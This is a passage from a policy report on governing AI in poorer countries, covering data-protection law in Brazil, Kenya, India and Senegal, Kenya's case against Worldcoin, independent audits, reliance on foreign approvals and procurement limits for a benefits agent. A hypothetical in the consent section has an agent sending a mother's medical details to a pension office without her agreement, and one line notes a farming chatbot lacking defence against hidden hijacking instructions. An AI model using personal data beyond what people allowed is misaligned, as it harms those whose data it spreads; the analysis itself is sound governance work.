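Brazil's act once promised that a person would review automated decisions on appeal. The government removed that requirement, and the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it in 2019, so a company may now use another program to conduct the review. An unusual provision compensates for this by letting the regulator audit a system for discrimination if the company refuses to explain a decision on the grounds that doing so would reveal trade secrets. That power is of little use without auditors. In September 2025 the government turned the regulator into a full regulatory agency and created 200 specialist posts, which gives Brazil a better chance than the other three of using the power.

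The head of Kenya's regulator has the most job security, since the post has a single six-year term and its holder has no reappointment to seek. But the regulator's fines are very small. In 2023 it fined Mulla Pride, a digital lender that had sent threatening messages to borrowers' contacts, just under 3 million shillings, or about $20,000 at the time. The "public interest" exemption could also excuse almost anything a ministry does, although the courts have not read it that broadly. Lawyers in the Worldcoin case cited a 2021 High Court ruling that the government had broken the law by introducing a national identity card without an impact assessment.

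Most of India's data-protection law is not yet in force. Parliament passed the act in August 2023, and the government published the rules in November 2025. The sections that create the Data Protection Board took effect immediately, and the rules for consent managers (companies that handle people's permissions to share data) followed a year later. The main duties on companies and ministries, and the Board's power to investigate breaches of those duties, are due to take effect in May 2027. As of December 2026, the Board therefore cannot act on a lender's scoring model, even if all four of its seats are filled.

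Even after May 2027, the act would do little for someone like Bismillah Bee, who lost her food card because software matched her husband to another man's car. The state may use people's data without their consent to decide on benefits. It will have to keep that data accurate, but people have the right to see and correct their data only if they consented to its use, so she could not use that right to make the state fix its record. One section that took effect immediately also made it easier for officials to refuse freedom-of-information requests for records about individuals. Campaigners use these requests to trace wrongful removals from benefits.

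### How Kenya stopped Worldcoin

Worldcoin scans people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb and gives them a digital identity meant to prove they are human. Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin. The project began collecting data in Kenya as early as May 2021, according to *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Each person who signed up received cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50.

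The High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) describes the regulator's actions, largely from the regulator's own account. The regulator noticed the scans in about March 2022, ten months after they began, and wrote to the company in April. The company sent an impact assessment in June. The regulator found the legal reasoning unclear and on 23 June told the company to restrict its use of Kenyans' data for 60 days, or until it gave a clear lawful basis. The company said in July that it had stopped the scans, but it kept its app running.

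On 14 September the company's lawyers told the regulator that it would go ahead with processing Kenyans' sensitive data. The next day the regulator issued the company's German arm a certificate of registration. The regulator evidently handled registration separately from its investigation, and the staff handling registration were mainly waiting for financial statements. The American parent got its certificate in April 2023, after it submitted its accounts.

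The court later called the September message "utter defiance" of the June directive, which is a little harsh because the 60 days had run out on 22 August. The company's conduct in 2023 is harder to excuse. On 30 May the regulator told it to immediately stop collecting sensitive data. The company replied in June that facial images weren't sensitive data and that it had a lawful basis. In July it launched the scans publicly, and more than 350,000 Kenyans signed up within a week, according to CIPIT.

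On 2 August the interior ministry suspended the project, and the data and communications regulators issued a joint warning. The data regulator also went to court. IAPP's *Kenya orders Worldcoin to cease iris scans, preserve collected data* (2023), a news brief from an association of privacy professionals, reports that a judge barred further collection and told the company to keep what it had gathered since April as evidence. In September the regulator cancelled both certificates. The data protection commissioner, whom the World Bank credits with the suspension, led an office that had been writing letters for over 15 months before it happened, and the scans stopped for good only when a ministry and a judge backed that office.

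The final ruling came from a separate case, brought in August 2023 by the Katiba Institute, which campaigns for Kenya's constitution, and four other organisations. The company argued that they should have complained to the regulator first. The judge disagreed, because the act lets only people whose data are at stake complain to the regulator, which ruled out the organisations. The regulator, though formally a defendant, supported the organisations on this point.

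On 5 May 2025 the court held that the project had broken the law. Some of the companies involved had never registered, the impact assessment was inadequate, nobody had shown that data sent abroad would be safe, and the Orb lacked the approval required for communications equipment. The judge also held that the consent was invalid, partly because operators had sometimes installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. That was a clear failure of consent. Her other ground, that the tokens were luring "desperate and poor Kenyans", is more debatable. People often accept money for unpleasant things, and a rule against paying for data would also stop a researcher from paying survey respondents.

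The court banned further collection on these terms and gave the companies seven days to destroy the data under the regulator's supervision. RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' biometric data after court ruling* reports that the regulator later said all the scans had been erased. The Katiba Institute welcomed this as proof that no technology is above the law. But the Kenyan newspaper Nation reported that some of the data had gone to servers in Germany and elsewhere. An official who watches a company delete its files can't be certain that no copy exists. The project's first stage had also been a "machine learning phase", but the order to destroy the biometric data doesn't mention any software the company had trained on them.

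### Senegal's refusal

Companies in Senegal need authorisation from the data-protection regulator, the CDP, before they use data in some sensitive ways. In 2023, IAPP reports, one company applied to monitor its employees with facial recognition, and the CDP refused because of the risk to their privacy.

The CDP also published a general decision that April, summarised in DataGuidance's *Senegal*. The CDP told employers to consider whether biometric devices are proportionate to their purpose, how long they keep the data and how they manage vendors, and it limited such devices to controlling access to buildings and recording working hours. An employer who wants to monitor staff by facial recognition can learn from the decision that this is not permitted, instead of filing an application. This saves work for the employer and the CDP, and the rule is simple enough for a clerk to apply.

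The regulator's caseload is manageable. In the second quarter of 2023 it handled 96 files, 34 of them requests for authorisation, according to DataGuidance. If each request took a lawyer two days, the 34 would keep one lawyer busy for the quarter. But if 5,000 organisations a year wanted to use AI on personal data, a country would need about 45 lawyers to review their requests at the same pace. Prior authorisation therefore makes sense only for a short list of risky uses.

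Refusals are rare. The CDP's *Avis Trimestriel* for the third quarter of 2025 records 20 authorisations, one refusal and three formal warnings. The regulator may be lenient, or companies may drop bad plans once they know they must explain them. The figures don't cover companies that never apply. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Senegal* explains that the state needs only a reasoned opinion from the CDP, not its authorisation, when it processes personal data automatically for purposes such as public safety. A police force could therefore receive the same objections to facial recognition as the employer did and install it anyway.

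### Why an order can work where a fine does not

Kenya's regulator could have fined Worldcoin at most 5 million shillings ($38,000) for a breach. The project was giving each person who signed up tokens worth 7,000 shillings, so the maximum fine equalled the cost of signing up 714 people. It had signed up nearly 500 times that many in a week, with tokens worth about $17.5 million. Even a company certain to be fined would have had little reason to abandon such a project.

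An order to stop a project costs the company whatever the project is worth to it, so Parliament doesn't have to guess the right amount in advance and the regulator doesn't have to collect anything. A court can also impose the order provisionally, in which case the company loses business every day while the case continues. Google and Meta can put off paying a fine for years while they appeal.

Worldcoin was an easy target in one respect, because it needed Orbs, operators and queues of people in Nairobi. Police could have seized the machines, and the court could serve papers on the company's Kenyan agents and lawyers. Clearview AI, by contrast, collected Europeans' photographs from the internet without a physical presence in Europe. A regulator's order has little effect if the regulator cannot enforce it, as the company's conduct after May 2023 showed.

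Brazil's experience suggests that this approach works against larger companies too. The regulator's first fine, in 2023, was 14,400 reais, or about $3,000. A year later it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, with a penalty of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply. The penalty was trivial for Meta, but the company stopped. The order gave the regulator leverage because Meta could not develop its AI products in Brazil as planned until it was lifted. Meta agreed to notify users and give them an easier way to object, and the regulator lifted the order about two months later. In January 2025 the regulator also told Tools for Humanity to stop paying Brazilians for iris scans.

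Stopping a system can hurt the people who rely on it. A regulator can refund a mistaken fine, but if it wrongly halts a clinic's diagnostic software, some patients will miss their diagnosis. Narrow orders reduce this danger. For example, a regulator could bar a ministry from using software to remove people from the rolls but let it keep using the same software to approve new applicants.

### Consent, open-ended agents and harm without personal data

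Consent protects people only if they can refuse. An employee whose boss wants to scan her face, or a mother who must tick a box to get a food ration, has no real choice. The World Bank describes consent in practice as box-ticking that gives communities little control. Regulators can protect people more by limiting what an organisation may do even with consent, as Senegal did for employers.

AI agents create a different difficulty, because the principle of purpose limitation is hard to apply to an open-ended task. Under this principle, which most of these laws follow, an organisation must say why it collects data and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) points out that privacy laws, including Nigeria's, still apply to AI tools that handle personal data.

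Suppose a man in Lagos asks an agent to "sort out my mother's pension". The agent reads his email for her pension number, finds a hospital letter, infers that she may qualify for a disability supplement, and sends her medical details to the pension office. Each step serves the request, but the hospital wrote the letter for her treatment, and she never agreed to any of this. Nobody could have listed the uses of her data beforehand because the agent chose them as it went.

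The agent's provider could ask for permission to use any data for any task, but that is too vague to count as specific consent. Kenya's rules, for instance, require separate consent for each kind of processing. If the agent instead asked at every step, its user would soon stop reading the questions. A workable compromise might let the agent read widely but require it to ask before sending health, financial or biometric data to anyone new. The law would also have to settle who the controller is, since the user chose the goal but the developer built the agent that chose the steps. Many data-protection laws also exempt people who handle data for purely personal purposes.

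Some harms involve no personal data. If a chatbot tells a whole district to plant maize two weeks early and the rains are late, farmers can lose their crop even though no one misused their data. The same is true when control software burns out a water pump's motor or a drone falls on a house. These cases fall under consumer law, product-safety law or a sector regulator, if the country has one that works. A Chilean environmental court handled one such case in 2024, when it revoked part of Google's permit for a data centre in a region short of water.

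These laws also do not guarantee that a system works well. A hospital can have a lawful basis, a complete assessment and secure servers, and still use software that misses half the tumours. The data protection authority may ask about accuracy, but its lawyers are badly placed to judge the answer, and a medicines agency would judge it better.

### Whether strict rules keep useful services out

Critics say that this much law is too heavy a burden for poor countries. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that AI is so new in Africa that regulating it now could stifle innovation and distract from more urgent problems. It adds that most countries there lack the conditions to enforce such rules.

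Good evidence from Europe shows that privacy law can reduce the supply of services. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store around the time the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. About a third of available apps left the market, and the number of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps were surely worthless or abusive, but Janssen and colleagues concluded that users lost a good deal of value from apps that nobody built. The cost of compliance would be harder for a small developer in Accra to bear than it is for Google. Brazil's order also reduced the supply of services, because Meta switched off its generative AI features there while it negotiated.

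The World Bank takes the opposite view, that clear rules help AI spread by making people and firms trust it more. In its survey, about 43 percent of 24 low- and lower-middle-income governments, or roughly ten, said that a lack of policies and standards was holding back their own use of AI. Officials may find it easier to admit to missing rules than to missing skills. The bank also cites a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 70 percent wanted more regulation. But in the same survey, 57 percent of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones, which generally have stricter rules. If regulation created trust, one might expect the reverse, although the two groups differ in many other ways.

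The European evidence is stronger than the polling because it measures what developers did, but it doesn't show that every rule is costly. Telling people that software refused them takes a text message, and reconsidering a few percent of refusals takes some staff time. But a start-up can fail while waiting for an overworked office to read its impact assessment. A country with few reviewers should therefore apply the notice and reconsideration rules to everyone, and reserve the review of impact assessments for systems that scan bodies, stop benefits or watch workers.

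Kenya provides a small piece of evidence that a data-protection law can allow useful AI. The country's data-protection act was six years old when Penda Health tested its AI tool for clinicians in Nairobi, and the act did not stop the clinics from using it.

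## Outside checks: independent audits, foreign approvals and funders' conditions

When a regulator's staff can't judge whether an AI system works, somebody outside the government may be able to. An auditor could examine the system, a foreign regulator may already have approved it, or the development bank that funded it could require a test. These outsiders may have specialists that the country lacks, but its citizens have little say over them.

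### How few audits there are

An audit examines a particular deployed system in a structured, independent way and documents the findings. Second-party auditors work with the organisation that runs or funds the system, so they can usually see its data. Third-party auditors have no such tie and often have to rely on public information.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published AI audits and assessments in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past ten years, or ten to fifteen under a stricter definition. They found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms, although it is unclear how many are still running. Britain, by comparison, had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024.

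Galdon Clavell and Magaard have a stake in this count. Their paper comes from the non-profit arm of Eticas, a company that sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Much of the record they describe is Eticas's own work, and they may well have missed audits by others. But even if they missed four out of five, regions where most of the world's people live would have had fewer than a hundred audits in ten years.

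Some outsiders found problems without the deployer's help. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires used the published method of a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta to find contamination in its training data. In the city of Buenos Aires, a court ordered a technical examination of a facial-recognition system that the law restricted to a list of fugitives. The examination showed that the system had run queries on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list, and in 2022 a judge declared the system unconstitutional. Amnesty International had no such court authority when it failed to get access to Telangana's Samagra Vedika.

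### Scores for 3.9 million children

The most revealing of Eticas's audits concerns software that a Latin American government uses to find children who need protection. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't name the country because of a confidentiality agreement. The model uses 280 pieces of information from seven sets of government records, covering 3.9 million children. Every month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with alerts for the 5 percent of children who score highest.

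The government presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted whether the state would put the child in a protection programme that separates children from their families. The developers had picked the one of five candidate outcomes that the model could predict best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The software therefore identifies children who resemble the agency's past cases.

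The developers reported a ranking score (AUC) of 0.94. This means that the model scores a randomly chosen child who was separated from their family higher than a randomly chosen child who wasn't 94 percent of the time. That is easier than it sounds, because only about 3 children in 1,000 are separated and most of the others are plainly at low risk. The AUC also doesn't show how many separated children the alerts miss, which depends on the alert threshold. At the threshold in use, the model detected 73 percent of them. A caseworker who heard that the model was "94 percent accurate" might ignore a child without an alert, even though more than a quarter of the separated children had none.

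If the government used the software for all 3.9 million children, the model would flag roughly 8,500 of the about 11,700 separated children and miss 3,200. It would flag 195,000 children in total, about 96 percent of whom were never separated. A flagged child is still about 15 times as likely to be separated as the average child, so the list would be useful for deciding whom to visit, but it would be a terrible basis for taking a child away.

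The audit also found that the developers had trained and tested the model without 16- and 17-year-olds or children with no information about their parents. The software still scored these children every month, although nobody knew how accurate their scores were.

Indigenous children received higher risk scores than other children, although the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model. Leaving it out mainly made the difference harder to monitor. The model rated citizen children as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, possibly because many migrant children have no national identity number and hardly appear in the records. These differences don't prove the scores are wrong, since real risks may differ between groups. Finding out would require comparing the model's mistakes in each group.

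Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Among other things, Eticas recommended telling caseworkers the detection rate instead of the AUC. Galdon Clavell and Magaard can't say whether the government followed any of the recommendations, and they assume the software is still running.

### Robot Laura and thirteen lighter assessments

The Inter-American Development Bank published the audit it commissioned of Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse. The auditor, Eticas, examined 2,874 records from one hospital. The model was designed to overestimate deaths in order to miss fewer of them, and it predicted that 31 percent of men would die when 17 percent did. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its alerts were right for 68 percent of men but only 39 percent of women. It was also more likely to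 miss young women who were in danger. Eticas advised the hospitals to warn their staff about this and to recalibrate the model. The software ran in 40 clinics and hospitals, so the results may differ elsewhere.

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas also assessed thirteen AI projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with GIZ, Germany's development agency. The projects included landslide warnings in Rwanda and software that estimates coffee yields from photographs in Uganda. Most were at an early stage, when changes are easier to make, so the assessors could ask the Ugandan team to remove farmers' names before it released any data. Another team had carefully tested the answers from its farming advice platform for Kenya and India, but the platform had no structured defence against hidden instructions that hijack a chatbot.

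Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't call these assessments audits, and the assessments are weak evidence about how the systems treat people once in use. They do show that developers will open their files when a funder asks. But a team that made every recommended change got no certificate, no advantage in public tenders and no extra money.

### When the auditor needs the client

Requiring more audits may achieve little if the deployer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports problems risks losing the client, and other deployers will prefer a more lenient one. The best test of a remedy involved Gujarat's pollution regulator, which also took part in the inspection experiment described earlier.

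Starting in 1996, Gujarat required its dirtier plants to hire private auditors, who were supposed to measure pollution three times a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, less than it cost to take the samples. Some auditors were evidently making up their readings. Auditors working under this system reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but when independent teams measured the same chimneys, 59 percent of readings were over the limit.

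The experiment covered 473 plants, and about half of them, chosen at random, switched to new rules for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then re-measured a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

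A simple inequality shows why the researchers changed several things at once. An auditor gains from a false report if

*B* + *R* > *q* × *L*

Here *B* is what the plant will pay for a false report, *R* is the value of the future business that a reputation for leniency brings, *q* is the chance that a re-check exposes the report, and *L* is what the auditor then loses. Random assignment removes most of *R*. With central payment, the plant can't withhold the fee to get a better result, but it can still offer a bribe. Re-checks raise *q*, and higher pay raises *L*. If an auditor falsifies readings at ten plants and each has a one-in-five chance of a re-check, the chance that at least one is re-checked is 89 percent. Without re-checks, *q* is close to zero, so even a small bribe is worth taking.

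Under the old rules, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new rules cut that share by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the scheme. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, according to Duflo and colleagues. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this fall as 28 percent.

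This is unusually strong evidence because the experiment measured the reform's effect on chimney emissions. But it tested the new rules only as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. An honest audit of a ministry's software would change much less if nobody could make the ministry act on it.

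Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that funded the study, reports that there were still no on-site re-checks four years later. Officials gave no reason, but a shortage of staff or money, or resistance from auditors, may explain it. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on similar schemes but changed nothing. Nobody has shown that Gujarat's partial version works, and the inequality gives some reason to doubt that it does.

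An AI regulator could copy the full scheme by charging deployers a fee, drawing auditors by lot and re-checking a fifth of their work. Re-checking requires results that a second auditor can reproduce, such as a chimney reading. Auditors may disagree about whether a system is fair, so the regulator could have them run the software on 1,000 past cases and report how many it got wrong for men, women and each region. Finding enough auditors would also be difficult. Gujarat had 42 private audit firms in the first year, and drawing lots would make little difference in a country with two.

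### Borrowing another regulator's judgement

Medicines regulators can avoid repeating each other's work through regulatory reliance, in which one authority gives significant weight to another's assessment when making its own decision. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), stresses that the relying authority remains responsible for that decision.

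Regulators rely on each other to different degrees. Several accept a single audit of a device maker's factory instead of each sending inspectors. Singapore shortens its review of a device that a recognised foreign authority has approved, but can still ask for more information. Australia and Britain accept some of each other's certificates with no further review. A small country can often start relying on other regulators without negotiating a treaty, by using their published decisions and documents from the manufacturer.

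Sharing reviews can save a lot of time. *Capacity building in medicines development and regulation in Africa* reports that new medicines have typically reached sub-Saharan Africa four to seven years after approval in a rich country, partly because each country reviewed them separately. Under a scheme in which WHO shares its assessments of diagnostic tests, countries registered 38 products in an average of 71 days. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers medicines rather than tests and includes the time companies took to apply.

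Regulators who rely on foreign approvals are meant to spend the time they save on work that nobody abroad can do for them. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) lists such work as watching for harm after a product goes on sale, checking what is on the market, and overseeing local manufacturers and distributors. A country that does none of this reduces its paperwork but leaves its own market unsupervised.

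Reliance also requires the product to be the same one the foreign regulator approved. Brazil's regulator requires a device to match the approved one in its technical specifications, intended use, manufacturer and study results. IMDRF adds that the relying regulator must decide what happens if the original authority later withdraws the product. For software, the relying regulator would need the exact version number and a promise from the vendor to report every significant update.

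### Where a foreign approval stops being informative

Mateen, Aryeetey and Darko (2025) argue in *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device* that one country's approval is less applicable in another for AI than for medicines. An AI system's accuracy depends much more on the data it receives, while a medicine acts on biology that people everywhere largely share. The US regulator, the FDA, also lets developers agree plans for updates in advance, so the version in a clinic may soon differ from the one a second country approved.

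An FDA approval also often rests on less evidence than people assume. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) found a registered trial for only 34 of the devices. Of the 34 trials, 23 took place only in the United States, nine reported results for any subgroup, and none reported them by language. The FDA cleared most of the devices because they were substantially equivalent to earlier ones. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, so they will have missed some. A device without a trial may still work well, but a clinic in Kampala can't tell from the approval whether it will.

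Even so, FDA clearance often eases a device's entry into poorer countries. *Noninvasive malaria detection beyond blood sampling* reports that Uganda has a special track for devices approved in IMDRF member countries, which include the United States, and that Ghana may rely on other regulators' decisions. According to Mateen and colleagues, Ghana's regulator was the only one in sub-Saharan Africa that systematically reviewed medical AI in December 2025.

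| Question | What a foreign approval can show | What is left to check locally |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer build and secure it properly? | Usually a good deal | Whether this is the same version |
| Does it recognise the disease? | Accuracy in patients like those tested | Accuracy in local patients, including those with HIV |
| Does it understand people? | Accuracy in the languages tested | Local languages, accents and words for symptoms |
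| Does it work with the clinic's equipment? | Results from the machines tested | Older machines, poor light, slow internet |
| Do staff respond correctly? | Very little | Whether patients get the treatment they need |

Some of these checks are fairly cheap. If software detects about 90 percent of cases of a disease, a regulator needs around 138 patients with the disease to estimate that rate within five percentage points. Finding that many by screening would mean examining 13,800 people if 1 percent have the disease. A hospital could instead run the software on stored X-rays from 138 patients whose disease a laboratory has confirmed. Those patients may be sicker than people found by screening, which would make the software look better than it is, but the test would still reveal a serious failure.

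Mateen and colleagues propose a similar division of work. WHO would examine confidential files on how developers built a generative model and test it for weaknesses. Once at least one country had validated the model locally, WHO would issue a digital certificate tied to that exact version. Other countries would then only have to test whether the model works for their own patients. This is a good division, though it depends on companies handing over their files.

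They also suggest that only countries able to monitor AI after approval should be allowed to rely on the kind of assessment WHO does now, such as its approval of tuberculosis software. This would exclude many of the countries that need help most. A better rule might let these countries start using the software in a few clinics that can report problems, then expand.

Outside medicine, there is often no foreign approval to rely on. For example, no equivalent of the FDA tests software that decides benefit claims. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU legally requires developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate AI in those jurisdictions can act on what they find. Government AI safety institutes, including Kenya's, concentrate on dangers from the most capable models, such as cyberattacks,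 so their tests won't show whether a ministry's chatbot gives pensioners wrong advice.

A smaller country can at least ask developers for documents they have already written. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that developers can easily give European customers detailed risk assessments and everyone else the minimum, because the model is the same and only the paperwork differs. If so, sending another country a copy would take the developer very little work.

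### Certificates and source code

Vendors may offer a certificate instead of an audit. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible and what records they keep. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that certification covers the organisation's processes and documents, not the behaviour of any system. A certifier could confirm that the child-welfare ministry had a written testing procedure without learning that the model scored teenagers, who were absent from its training data. A buyer would at least know that someone at the vendor is supposed to handle complaints. But nearly all the bodies that accredit certifiers are in rich countries, and a small local developer may not be able to afford certification.

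Trade agreements can limit what an outside checker may demand. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, bars governments from requiring access to a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling its software, except when a regulator or court needs the code for a specific investigation. A country that signs a similar clause without this exception may be unable to inspect a system even after people complain.

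Source code is less useful than it sounds, however. It shows how the developer trained a machine-learning system, but the system's behaviour depends mostly on the data and the millions of numbers it learned from that data. Eticas found the faults in the child-welfare model by comparing its scores with what happened to the children. A country with little bargaining power should therefore give priority to obtaining logs, past decisions and the right to run test cases.

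### Sharing specialists across borders

If reviewing a medical AI product takes two specialists three months, reviewing 20 products a year takes ten specialists, more than most small countries could hire or keep busy. Ten countries could do it together by supplying one specialist each. Southern African countries already assess medicines jointly through ZAZIBONA, a scheme named after its first four members, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. Each country still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine.

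Mateen and colleagues would rather fund bodies such as the African Medicines Agency than build up a large AI programme at WHO. Their affiliations include that agency and Ghana's regulator, so they aren't neutral, but their argument is reasonable. A regional team can test software on patients and in languages from its own region, and the expertise stays there when a donor's project ends.

Regulators can also investigate together. The British and Australian privacy regulators jointly investigated Clearview AI from 2020, then each reached a decision under its own country's laws. A joint investigation would let poorer countries share the cost of the few people who can read a system's logs. It might also weaken a company's threat to leave. Meta, for example, would find it harder to abandon all of West Africa than Nigeria alone.

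Cooperation between regulators also has drawbacks. Regulators often need legal agreements before they can exchange confidential files, and IMDRF warns that these take a long time to negotiate. Member countries may disagree about whose products to review first. If a shared team approves a faulty system, every member is exposed to it, so each country should keep the power to suspend a system without waiting for its neighbours.

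### Whether the problem is money

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the lack of audits is "not, at root, a capacity problem but a funding problem". They say people will learn to do audits if someone pays for them. Every project in their own record happened because a development bank, an aid agency or a UN programme chose to pay for it. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 but gives about $21 million, less than half of one percent, to oversight.

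Audits would require little money. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development, most of it through about a dozen institutions. One percent of that would pay for 70 to 120 audits a year at $50,000 each. The $50,000 figure is an assumption, but even if an audit cost $200,000, the same money would pay for more audits in one year than the paper found in ten years.

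But their own evidence doesn't fully support the claim. They later call state capacity "the binding constraint" and give the example of a landslide warning that is useless unless somebody can carry it to the village. The child-welfare audit had a funder, skilled auditors and broad access to data, but nobody could force the ministry to publish the report or fix the model. Money would probably produce more auditors within a few years, but it is less likely to produce officials who can read an audit, change the software and retrain the caseworkers.

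Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of every grant or loan for AI, and to secure publication in the contract, before anyone knows the findings. To their knowledge, no major funder does this yet. Medicine has a hopeful precedent. In 2005, journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and registrations tripled within two years. The journals gave up little by requiring this, because researchers needed to publish in them.

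Funders have less leverage over AI than journals have over researchers. Brazil's plan alone averages about $850 million a year, more than the estimated total for all development funders, although much of that won't go to deployed systems. Police forces and large countries can buy AI with their own money. The condition would have the most effect in small, aid-dependent countries, which are also the least able to refuse it.

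Making audits a condition of funding raises the question of sovereignty. IMDRF says that no outside institution should force a regulator to rely on another authority's assessments, and the same objection applies to audits. Voters can't remove the head of a foreign development bank as they can a minister who ignores a bad report. If foreign auditors report to the bank, the ministry may learn to satisfy the bank instead of the people whose benefits it stops. A government that resents the condition may also borrow from a lender that doesn't require audits.

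Funders have a conflict of interest too. A bank that lent $50 million for a welfare system doesn't want to hear that the system removes the wrong people, and if it chooses and pays the auditor, it is in roughly the same position as Gujarat's plants were. The conflict is greater if the funder also supplies the technology. In May 2026 the Gates Foundation and Anthropic announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility that includes credits for using Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome the partnership's ambition but worry that many services will depend on one company's model and on tests that the company designed.

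The Gujarat rules suggest a way to reduce both problems. Several funders could pay into a common pool, and a body in the region could keep a list of auditors and assign them to audits by lot. The auditor would send the report to the funder, the ministry and the country's national audit office on the same day. The ministry could have 60 days to reply and to remove personal data, after which the audit office would publish the report whether or not the ministry agreed.

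The national audit office is a natural choice because nearly every country has one, and it usually has a legal right to government records. Its staff may know little about AI at first, but they can ask each year whether the ministry has made the changes it promised. The grant should set aside money for a second audit two or three years later, because the software will probably still be running after the funder has left.

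## Limits set before deployment: purchasing, staged autonomy and the means to stop

An audit two years after launch does little for people the software harmed in its first month. A ministry has more power before it lets the software act, and before it signs the contract, while the vendor still wants its business. Limits set at those stages need few inspectors, because the contract and the payment system apply them every day.

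A hypothetical district benefits office receives 200 new claims a day. Deciding a claim from scratch takes a clerk 15 minutes, so the office used to need nine clerks for the work. Seven have left, and the remaining two can decide 48 claims a day. The ministry offers the office an AI agent that can read applications, search registers, write to claimants, decide claims and order payments. The two clerks will review its work.

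### Buying only what the office can govern

The World Bank advises governments to buy only AI that they can govern. A ministry that can barely run a tender should not order a custom-built model, because nobody there will be able to maintain it. The bank cites studies in which one in six IT projects overran its budget by about 200 percent. The benefits office should therefore buy a ready-made product, on terms that two clerks and a district manager can use.

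Before launch, the vendor should have to show that the agent works on old claims from this district, with separate results for different regions and groups. The bank also suggests making vendors disclose what data they trained a model on and what it is meant to optimise, so that the supplier has to do the explaining. The ministry can enforce such terms without a court by withholding part of the payment. If the contract is worth $60,000 a year and the ministry withholds 20 percent, $12,000 stays unpaid until the agent passes.

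The office also needs logs it can open without the vendor's help. They should show which documents the agent read, which registers it searched and what it did next. The vendor should have to announce every significant update.

The agent's parts should be replaceable. Over a few years, a system accumulates corrections, settings and records of past decisions, and a ministry that can't take these with it when it changes vendors has to start again. The World Bank recommends that the contract make all of this material government property, in a format that other software can read. It also recommends against tying the system to one AI model or accepting exclusivity clauses. Vendors may charge more for such terms, but without them, switching vendors would become more expensive every year.

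One named official should be responsible for the system, with the authority to suspend it and a budget that continues after launch. The bank would prefer a small permanent team. Forty districts could share such a team at the ministry, but each district still needs someone on site with the authority to stop the system.

Finally, the office needs a fallback plan. If the agent stops for a week, the clerks will decide 240 claims and 760 will wait. The plan should cover which claims go first, which neighbouring office can lend clerks, and how existing recipients will continue to be paid.

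Many of these terms come too late if the ministry waits for the formal contract to set them. The World Bank warns that free pilots and donor-funded packages build up connections and records until the vendor has effectively won the contract. The same terms should therefore apply to the pilot.

A district office cannot dictate terms to a large foreign company, and a small country may not do much better. The bank suggests that governments buy together, as they do with vaccines. Estonia, Finland and Iceland already jointly own a data exchange platform. Joint buying takes a long time to negotiate, but one ministry can at least write a single contract for all its districts.

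### What the agent can do and what it may do

The agent's ability to order payments is no reason to let it do so. Zheng and colleagues give a procedure for separating what a system can do from what it should be allowed to do. Reviewers first assess the system's abilities, which set a ceiling on its permitted autonomy. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they go down a level and ask again. If even the lowest level is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

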